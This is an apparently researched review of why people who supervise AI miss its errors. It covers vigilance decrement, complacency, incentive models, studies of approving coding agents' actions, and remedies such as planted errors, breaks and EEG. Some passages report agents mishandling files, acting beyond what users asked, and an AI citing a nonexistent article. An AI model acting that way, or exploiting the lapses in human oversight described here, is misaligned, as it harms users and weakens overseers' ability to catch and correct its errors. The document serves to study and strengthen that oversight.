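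People who check an AI's figures may still be subject to the decrement. Twelve minutes is much shorter than a shift, and 20% of the trials contained a signal. In laboratory studies of vigilance the share is typically 2% to 5%, according to Grier and colleagues, and it can be lower still in real work. The same few researchers also ran most of the recent experiments. Still, there is now better evidence that people lapse and adopt a stricter criterion than that they lose sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate reject the idea that sensitivity never falls, and they recommend repeating the kind of comparison that See and colleagues made, using methods that can tell these changes apart.

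### Low prevalence, complacency and sleepiness

An operator may miss many errors for reasons that have little to do with how long she has been watching. One is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 for visual searches such as looking for weapons in luggage. The effect depends on rarity, so it can be present from the start of a shift.

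In a 1969 study by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger than the others. The researchers varied the share of rows containing this target, the larger disc, from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, participants had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which indicates a stricter criterion. The criterion also rose somewhat over time, particularly when targets were rare, while d′ did not fall.

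To separate the two effects, we could randomly assign operators to batches with 5% or 50% errors and compare their hit rates in the first ten minutes. Any difference is due to prevalence. A further fall between the first ten minutes and the last, with prevalence held constant, is a vigilance decrement. We should tell operators the error rate in advance, because otherwise they have to learn it as they work, and some of the fall over time may be due to the low-prevalence effect.

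A stricter criterion can be the right response to rarity. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the criterion that minimises total harm is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss)] ÷ d′

Suppose a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful and d′ is 2. When half of the outputs are wrong, the best criterion is 0 and the operator catches 84% of the errors. When 5% are wrong, the best criterion is about 1.5 and she catches only 32%. Using this higher criterion would be a mistake only if misses were worse than false alarms, as they often are. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0 even when only 5% of the outputs are wrong.

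Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, because you trust it. The vigilance decrement doesn't require trust, since people missed the skips of Mackworth's clock without having to trust it. To test for complacency, we could give two groups the same outputs for the same length of time, but tell one group that the outputs come from a reliable AI and the other that they come from a trainee. If the first group opens fewer of the source documents from the beginning, trust is the likely reason. Counting how often people open the documents is better than counting misses, since someone who checks carelessly can still catch the errors by luck.

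*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which operators checked a highly reliable system less as its failures became rarer. To tell whether they were complacent, we also need to know how much checking was warranted, because a system that fails less often needs less checking.

Sleepiness depends on when an operator last slept and on the time of day, so it can impair her before the watch begins. The usual test is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a button as soon as a timer starts and researchers count the slow responses, often those of half a second or more. Klein and Feltmate report that versions as short as three minutes detect the effects of lost sleep. An operator who is slow on this test before the watch is probably sleepy. If she is fast before the watch and much slower after two hours, time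 on task is the more likely cause.

Drowsiness and the vigilance decrement can also combine. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people are poorly suited to monitoring for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep. But the decrement doesn't seem to be just drowsiness. Martin (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, found that the pupil's response to the task changed as performance declined, but its baseline size, which researchers often use as a sign of general alertness, did not.

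### When checking less makes sense

Checking takes time, and an operator who spends it on one output can't spend it on another. If we ignore false alarms, a check is worthwhile when:

chance that the output is wrong × chance that the operator notices × harm prevented > cost of the check

Suppose an AI writes appointment reminders for a clinic. One in 200 is wrong, a wrong reminder costs £20 on average, and the operator notices 84% of errors, so each check saves about 8p on average. If a check takes a minute and her time costs £18 an hour, it costs 30p, and she is right not to read every reminder. If the same AI calculates drug doses with the same error rate, and a wrong dose does £5,000 worth of harm on average, each check saves £21, and it would be complacent to skip it.

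The calculation relies on an error rate that can change when a developer updates the system. An operator who checks none of the reminders will not find out until patients complain. If she reads 20 of the 400 reminders the AI writes each day and an update raises the error rate to 5%, she will see about one wrong reminder a day and will probably notice a problem within a few days. Checking a small sample therefore helps her detect changes in the error rate as well as catch individual errors. Planted errors, which are known mistakes put among real cases, can show whether she is still reading the sample carefully.

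An operator who checks less may save a minute, but a patient may suffer the resulting error, so the amount of checking that seems reasonable to the operator may be too little for the patient.

Choosing to check only some outputs is also different from losing attention, even if the operator looks at the same number in both cases. An operator who decides to read every dose but only sample the reminders puts her attention where an error would do the most harm, whereas one whose mind wanders after an hour may miss a wrong dose as easily as a wrong reminder.

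## Evidence on attention in people who supervise AI

An operator who misses an AI's error late in a shift may have lost attention, stopped expecting errors, or decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

### Cockpits, cars and hospitals

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Operators still have to step in when the system fails, but they rarely do the work by hand, so they are out of practice when they most need the skill. The rest of the time they have to watch a system that nearly always works, and Bainbridge cited vigilance research to argue that people can't do this well for more than about half an hour. An alarm could monitor the system instead, but someone would still have to notice if the alarm failed.

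In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a simple flight simulator to test how well people monitor an automated system. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any faults it missed. The share of faults it corrected stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 82% of the missed faults when that share varied, but only about 33% when it was constant.

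The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, as a vigilance decrement might, but neither time nor the rarity of misses alone can explain it. Sessions were equally long in both conditions, and the system missed as many faults when its reliability was constant, averaged over the two levels, as when it alternated. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught the misses reliably whether or not the system's reliability varied. People who had seen the system behave consistently seem to have given more of their attention to steering and fuel. These results are better evidence of complacency than of an inability to keep watching.

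In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators concluded that the driver had failed to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Since she wasn't watching, the crash isn't evidence that people get worse at watching the longer they do it, though a long, uneventful drive may make a phone more tempting.

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) applies a framework that Macrae had developed from that crash to the use of AI in English healthcare. One risk in the framework is "invisible automation", which covers gaps in the processes that keep people aware of what a highly automated system is doing. Macrae interviewed 35 people between 2019 and 2021, but only six were clinicians, and about half worked for regulators or other national bodies. Interviews can identify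 demands that AI may place on clinicians' attention, but they can't measure how many errors clinicians miss or whether they miss more at the end of a shift.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. According to the summary in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was before they started.

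Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate performed better than those whose AI was 85% accurate because they put in more effort. They spent more time on each application and learned where the AI was weak, while recruiters with the more accurate AI worked faster and delegated more to it.

The recruiters seem to have chosen to check less. They knew the AI's accuracy from the start, and the comparison is between groups, not between the beginning and end of a session. The rarity of errors is also an unlikely explanation, because even the AI with 85% accuracy was wrong on about one résumé in seven.

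Someone who accepted every answer from the 99% AI would be right about 99% of the time, and a careful recruiter with a 75% AI could hardly do better, so the result doesn't mean that employers should buy worse AI. The experiment predates the AI agents that many people now supervise, but its age matters less than it would in a test of a particular model, because Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy, not the technology behind it.

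### Why a better AI can be harder to oversee

The recruiters with the 85% AI may have made a sensible decision from their own point of view, since they saved time and someone else would have to work with the person they chose. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, developed an economic model of this problem in 2025. They call their result the human-AI contracting paradox. The argument has three premises:

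1. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and the operator can't tell in advance which outputs contain them.
2. Checking an output takes effort, whether or not it contains an error.
3. The employer can't see how much effort the operator makes, so any reward for checking has to depend on results.

It follows that the reward for a good result must grow as errors become rarer, or the operator will stop checking.

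This example simplifies Bastani and Cachon's model. Suppose an operator values the effort of checking one output at $1, catches 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks, and earns a bonus for each error she finds. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, she finds an error in one check out of 25, so the bonus must be at least $25 to repay her effort. If the AI improves until only 0.5% are wrong, she finds an error in one check out of 250, and the bonus must be at least $250.

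The employer's average cost is $1 per output in both cases, because the operator earns the larger bonus less often. The cost rises sharply if the employer can see only whether the final decision was right, and so has to pay for correct decisions without knowing whether the operator or the AI deserves the credit. When 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a check raises the chance of a correct decision from 99.5% to 99.9%. For this improvement to be worth $1 to the operator, each correct decision must earn her $250, and she now earns that bonus on almost every output.

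| | 5% of outputs wrong | 0.5% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checks needed to find one error | 25 | 250 |
| Bonus needed for each error found | $25 | $250 |
| Average bonus paid per output | $1 | $1 |
| Reward needed for each correct decision | $25 | $250 |
| Average reward paid per output | $24.75 | $249.75 |

If every error that gets through costs the employer $5,000 and the error rate is 0.5%, a check that takes $1 of effort prevents $20 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But an employer who can pay only for correct decisions would have to spend about $250 per output to get that check, and would lose less money by accepting the errors.

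Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants, then:

expected payment ≥ C / p

More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus only for a perfect record, might slow the growth in cost, but Yin and colleagues showed that the cost still rises without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. If the operator values every extra dollar equally, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p).

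According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, a firm might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. An earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, also implies that a firm may invest less in reliability when it wants a person to make an effort. These are theoretical predictions, not observations of what firms do.

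Less drastic responses are also possible under these premises. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the outputs, 5% of that tenth are wrong, and the bonus per error falls from $250 to $25 if the operator can recognise those outputs. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier. Reducing the effort of a check from $1 to 10 cents would lower the bonus to $25 as well. Neither source tests its proposal in an experiment.

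### Duty, audits and monitoring

The simplest objection to the model is that people don't check only for money. A nurse checks a drug dose because a wrong one could kill a patient. The model can include her sense of duty as a personal reward for preventing an error. If that reward is worth $100 of effort to her, she will check when 5% of doses are wrong, because finding each error takes $25 of effort. She will stop when 0.5% are wrong and finding each one takes $250. So duty may only delay the point at which she stops checking, unless the harm is so serious that she would make almost any effort to prevent it.

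Some evidence suggests that people make more effort when the stakes are higher. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made diagnoses with an AI's support, and those for whom the researchers raised the stakes took longer (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation). This result is equally consistent with a sense of duty and with a judgment that the extra effort was worthwhile. It doesn't show whether people would still make the extra effort if the AI were almost always right.

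Yin and colleagues show that auditing ordinary outputs at random doesn't help if pay still depends on accuracy. If the employer audits one decision in ten and pays only for audited decisions, each correct one must earn $2,500 to motivate the same checking, so the average cost is still about $250 per output. Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer decides how common they are.

However, the proof assumes that pay can't be negative. Suppose the employer could fine the operator $250 for each wrong decision. At an error rate of 0.5%, she would then have reason to check if she were paid about $1.25 per output, which covers her effort and the fines for errors she still misses. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit may work similarly. The model also leaves out false alarms. A doctor who could lose her licence for a missed bleed but not for an unnecessary scan has a reason to order more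 scans, however carefully she looks.

The model also assumes that operators know how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens when workers misjudge what an AI can do. An operator who believes a 5% error rate is 0.5% will ask for ten times the bonus or do a tenth of the checking her employer expects.

Finally, employers might be able to observe effort, which would make the third premise false. Software can record how long an operator spends on each output and whether she opens the source document. Experiments are needed to test whether such records distinguish careful checking from superficial checking.

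### Programmers who check an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people oversee AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little help. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing well. Others didn't notice they had stopped until something went wrong. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

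The researchers then gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six short tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code had an obvious defect and failed an automatic test, and in two its code had a silent defect and passed. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the full charge as the balance instead of zero.

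Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required test, but many of these checks were too general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own work. A relevant check produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant. High confidence didn't reliably indicate success, since participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating.

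An employer who counted checks would have learned little. Time was more informative, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. But some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the defects they found. And if pay depended on time spent, operators could just take longer. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements weren't a reliable guide.

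The results don't show a vigilance decrement. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, even though their physiological arousal fell during the session. However, they saw their results after the first three tasks, and some became suspicious when they learned what they had missed. This feedback, or practice, could have hidden a decline. The low-prevalence effect can't explain the misses, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect.

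Participants missed some defects because they chose to put in less effort. One said they did so because the tasks felt unimportant. But many did try to check and looked for the wrong thing. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, compared with 57% for the seven who called themselves advanced. These groups are small, but it makes sense that someone who can't read the code easily would struggle to see what is wrong with it.

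Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax. But only six people had the task in between, and there was no overall difference between silent defects that came before an obvious failure and those that came after. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the finding suggestive.

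People also need time to adjust when an AI gets worse. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), researchers lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through a task. Participants' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. The change in reliability caused the drop, and the recovery is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, in which performance worsens over time.

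### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users reject the agent's plans for tasks much more often, 39% of the time.

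Anthropic suggests that such a high approval rate means many users click without reading, which is plausible, but the rate alone can't show it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every request and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, compared with 100% for someone who reads nothing. Users who reject 3% may be rejecting many harmless commands because they want the work done differently. They may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with.

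The settings people choose are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off all permission requests at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. These users have chosen not to check commands one at a time, which is different from losing attention during a long watch.

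*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went ahead automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. Reading such a request more attentively wouldn't help much. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

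Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and what the action could do. They warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request may be tired of it, so software shouldn't treat those approvals as a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The interviews suggest that both choice and fatigue affect how closely people examine requests, but neither study reports how well people detected bad requests over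 time.

Experience with an agent seems to change how people supervise it. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), says that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more. They may be moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, since we would expect carelessness alone to reduce interruptions. This change saves effort but gives them a monitoring task. These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show what happens to anyone's attention within a session.

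### Do operators get worse during a session?

There is little direct evidence on how well people detect a current AI's errors as they spend longer on a task. The closest is an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the command did no harm.

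They blocked it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is what a vigilance decrement would look like, but at least three other explanations fit. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so a tester who saw it after 50 harmless requests had also learned that danger was rare. Repetition may matter more than time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. Finally, the environment existed only for the study, so testers had little reason to worry about damage, and some may have decided early on to approve everything.

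The testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those tested earlier. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and people who approve requests without reading them get through more. Suppose careful testers block 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 4%. If four in five of those tested early are careful but only one in 16 of those tested late is, the block rate would fall from 17% to 5%, as far as it did in the experiment, without anyone becoming less attentive.

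The experiment also can't show why detection declined. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands, so they may have become worse at recognising danger, more reluctant to block anything, or more likely not to look at all. Without that figure, the comparison with Anthropic's automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, is also weaker, because a tester who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the automatic check the default. Still, 13.6% is a very low detection rate for a command that was meant to be clearly dangerous, and the early rate was only 17%, so most people missed the command even before a long session could have tired them.

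Companies could gather evidence from ordinary use on how people's attention changes over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes measuring whether people disagree with an agent less and less often. This would take little work, because nobody would need to know which outputs were wrong. But disagreement should also fall when the agent improves or when users learn to give it clearer instructions, so a falling rate would be a reason to test people's attention but wouldn't prove that they had lost it.

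## Tested remedies for lapses of vigilance

An operator may miss an AI's errors because she has watched for too long, errors are rare, she has too little to do or she sees no reason to make an effort. These causes need different remedies. A break may restore someone who is tired, but it won't help someone who has learned that the AI is nearly always right. Researchers have tested most of the remedies on older automation or on tasks with no automation, so it is uncertain how well they would work with AI.

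### Breaks, shorter watches and rotation

In Mackworth's clock experiment, people recovered fully after a half-hour break, and some regulators now require breaks. EU rules let airport staff screen X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they must rest for ten minutes or switch to another task. Even 20 minutes may be too long. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decrement typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15.

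Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested the 20-minute limit at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20, and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. The X-ray system added images of fictional weapons and bombs to some bags, so the researchers could count how many each screener caught. In the longer sessions, the share caught was stable when the workload was low or average, and fell over time only when screeners had many images to check per minute, because they sped up. Buser and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners who checked more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the fictional threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

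The screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, and on average they stopped after 35 minutes. Those still working after 50 minutes may have been the ones who felt alert. The study is therefore better evidence for letting people choose when to stop than for making everyone work an hour. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), an earlier simulation study, found that ten-minute breaks didn't improve professional screeners' performance over an hour. But screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, which may be reason enough to provide breaks.

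The largest studies come from breast cancer screening in England, where two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If both read a batch in the same order, they may be tired when they reach the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues had the second reader reverse the order for a random half of 37,688 batches, which covered almost 1.2 million women in total. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and in 0.87% when they were the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

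A later analysis of the trial's data, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), suggests why reversing the order didn't help. Neither reader got worse at finding cancer. They detected as large a share of cancers after 200 cases without a break as at the start. Readers did become less willing to call women back for further tests. The recall rate fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% by the 200th case, which spared many healthy women unnecessary tests.

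A break of 20 minutes or more largely reversed this change, so breaks seem to have made readers more suspicious without helping them find more cancers. The researchers therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions, with readers choosing the length. But the readers in the study chose when to take breaks, so the comparison isn't a randomised test. A stricter criterion may also not be as harmless elsewhere. In a Norwegian study that the same paper describes, radiologists raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women after 100 cases, but they also found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000, or one fewer for every 50 false alarms avoided.

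Long shifts are a separate problem, because someone who has worked for ten hours may be sleepy however many breaks she has had. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports needed major corrections, compared with 1% before that. The study didn't assign shift lengths at random, but shorter shifts are still a sensible precaution.

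How people spend a break may matter less than having one. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* found that rest and exercise restored vigilance to a similar degree in a laboratory task. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments in which viewing pictures of nature had no clear advantage over other activities. Rotating between tasks has less direct support. EU rules treat a change of task as equivalent to rest, but the airport study didn't compare the two. An operator who moves from checking one AI to checking another may also get little relief.

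It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* recommends that researchers measure performance for at least 30 minutes and show that a remedy works for the whole session. None of these studies of breaks involved people checking an AI's work.

### Planted errors

Planting errors makes operators encounter them more often. Many airports already do this with threat image projection, the system that supplied the fictional weapons in Buser and colleagues' study. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system also gives screeners feedback on whether they were right, which they would otherwise rarely get because real threats are uncommon. In the field study, about 2% of the images contained a fictional threat.

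The best test of the principle is *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007), a laboratory study of ways to counter the low-prevalence effect. Several attempts to change people's criterion failed. But short periods of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better criterion afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback stopped. In a 2020 simulation by Buser and colleagues, professional screeners also changed their criterion with prevalence.

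The same method could work with AI. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, five of them wrong, and the employer adds 45 outputs with planted errors. The operator sees 50 errors in 1,045 outputs, so the prevalence rises from 0.5% to about 4.8%. The table shows what would happen if her d′ were 2, she considered misses and false alarms equally harmful, and she adjusted her criterion perfectly to the prevalence.

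| | Real errors only | With 45 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to check | 1,000 | 1,045 |
| Errors among them | 5 | 50 |
| Her criterion | 2.65 | 1.50 |
| Chance that she catches an error | 5% | 31% |
| Real errors caught, on average | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| False alarms, on average | 0.1 | 6.3 |

The operator is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but she is more willing to flag outputs as wrong. For 45 extra checks and about six extra false alarms, she catches 1.3 more real errors. That is worthwhile if the outputs are drug doses, but it may not be for appointment reminders. Real operators probably adjust less, so the benefit could be smaller. Someone also has to invent the planted errors and make sure that none gets through when the operator misses it. In the airport study, staff rescreened every bag with a fictional threat.

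Planted errors also provide an estimate of how many real errors an operator catches. If she catches 36 of the 45, her catch rate is 80%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

catch rate ± 1.96 × √[catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of planted errors]

This gives a range from 68% to 92%. Halving its width would take four times as many planted errors. If she also finds four real errors, dividing by 0.8 suggests there were about five and she missed one. But this estimate is unreliable for a single batch. Even if she catches exactly 80% of errors in the long run, there is a 33% chance that she catches all five and a 26% chance that she misses two or more. The estimate is more reliable over a month, when there are more errors of both kinds to count.

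The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required knowledge of the rules for counting emissions. If an employer plants only swapped digits while the real errors are an even mix of the two, it will measure a catch rate of 82% when the true rate is about 57%. The employer also can't plant kinds of error it hasn't thought of, so the estimate will probably be too high for an AI that fails in new ways.

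Planted errors may also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with fictional threats from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of weapons.

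Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fictional threats, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which airport staff missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The two figures come from different tests, and the undercover team may have hidden its items better, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people who catch most planted errors will also catch most real ones. The study of realism didn't test whether planted threats help screeners catch real ones.

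### Sorting cases with AI

An AI can also raise prevalence by choosing which cases people check. Suppose a second AI ranks the 1,000 outputs by how suspicious they look, and the top 100 include four of the five errors. An operator who checks only these sees a prevalence of 4%. If she behaves like the operator in the table, she catches 1.1 errors on average instead of 0.25, while checking a tenth as many outputs.

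However, the fifth error is now certain to get through. It may also be the most dangerous one, because a sorting AI built on a similar model could make the same mistake as the AI it checks. The correct outputs among the 100 are also the ones that look most like errors, so her d′ would probably be lower than before. Checking a random sample of the other 900 would at least show whether the sorting had begun to fail.

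Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which tested AI sorting in breast cancer screening of about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half of the women, an AI scored the mammograms, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 when two read every case, and they did 44% fewer readings. The AI also showed radiologists its scores and marked suspicious areas, so it is unclear whether reading a set of cases with a higher proportion of cancers contributed to the gain. The trial is still the most relevant evidence here because it tested AI in routine work and counted real cancers.

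### Returning the task to the operator

Adaptive automation moves work between person and machine as conditions change. One version temporarily returns an automated task to the operator, so that she isn't only watching. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator like the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine gauges from the automated system for ten minutes. Others did so only if they had been missing too many of the system's failures, and a control group never did.

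In an experiment with simple automation from the 1990s, all the groups caught few failures of the automated gauges in the first 40 minutes. The two adaptive groups then handled the gauges manually for ten minutes. Once the gauges were automatic again, both groups caught significantly more failures than before. The experiment can't show whether practice, a change of activity or seeing the gauges' behaviour first-hand caused the improvement, and it tracked the groups for at most 40 minutes afterwards. The automation's failures were also easier to define than a mistake in an AI-written report.

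Manual work reduces accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the operator. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and an operator who is right 80% of the time does ten minutes of every hour by hand. If she catches none of the AI's errors, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 92.5%. To make up for this, she would have to catch 60% of the AI's errors in the other 50 minutes without rejecting any right answers. She would lose less accuracy if she gave her own answers first during those ten minutes and then compared them with the AI's. She would still do the task herself, and the AI could catch some of her mistakes.

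### Pay and accountability

Someone who doesn't care about the result may stop checking even when she is rested and errors are common. A £0.75 bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A larger bonus might work, and planting errors would reduce the payment needed per error. In the earlier example, an employer had to pay $250 for each error found when 0.5% of outputs were wrong. If planted errors raised that share to 4.8%, about $26 per error, real or planted, would compensate the checker for the same effort.

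Holding people accountable for their decisions has shown more promise. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. This was a short laboratory experiment with older automation, and people may behave differently after a year of being accountable for an AI that is almost always right.

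Airports already combine accountability with planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that, under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few fictional threats and require them to pass a test before returning to work. The prospect of retraining gives screeners a reason to look for fictional threats, but it protects passengers only if the same effort also finds real ones.

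### Eye tracking and brain signals

A machine could also monitor the operator and warn her when her attention slips. Eye tracking can detect that a driver is looking at her phone, but it is less useful when an operator looks straight at an error without recognising it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, eye movements didn't reliably show whether programmers had found a defect.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Researchers have trained models to detect the vigilance decrement from EEG in people and tasks that weren't in the training data. If this worked reliably, operators could take breaks when they needed them instead of on a fixed schedule. A warning system has to work for each individual, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that the decrement may be clearer in a group's average than in one person's results.

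Two virtual-reality studies instead used EEG to help a team when an AI misled its members. In the first, *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people watched a landscape from a simulated drone and judged whether objects on the ground were targets. A coloured frame around each object showed the AI's answer. Participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer and then rated their confidence. The researchers later combined the recordings to simulate teams of up to eight people.

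The table shows how often teams of eight were right in dim light, depending on how the researchers combined their answers.

| Method | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Members weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| EEG signals alone | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| EEG signals and stated confidence | 63.2% | 93.3% |

When the AI was wrong, a majority vote was worse than guessing because the AI's answer had misled most of the team. A computer model that used only brain activity (EEG) from before each response did much better. The best individuals did better still, at 82.6%, though a real team may not know in advance who they are. Across all cases, the advantage of EEG was small because the AI was usually right, and so were the people who followed it.

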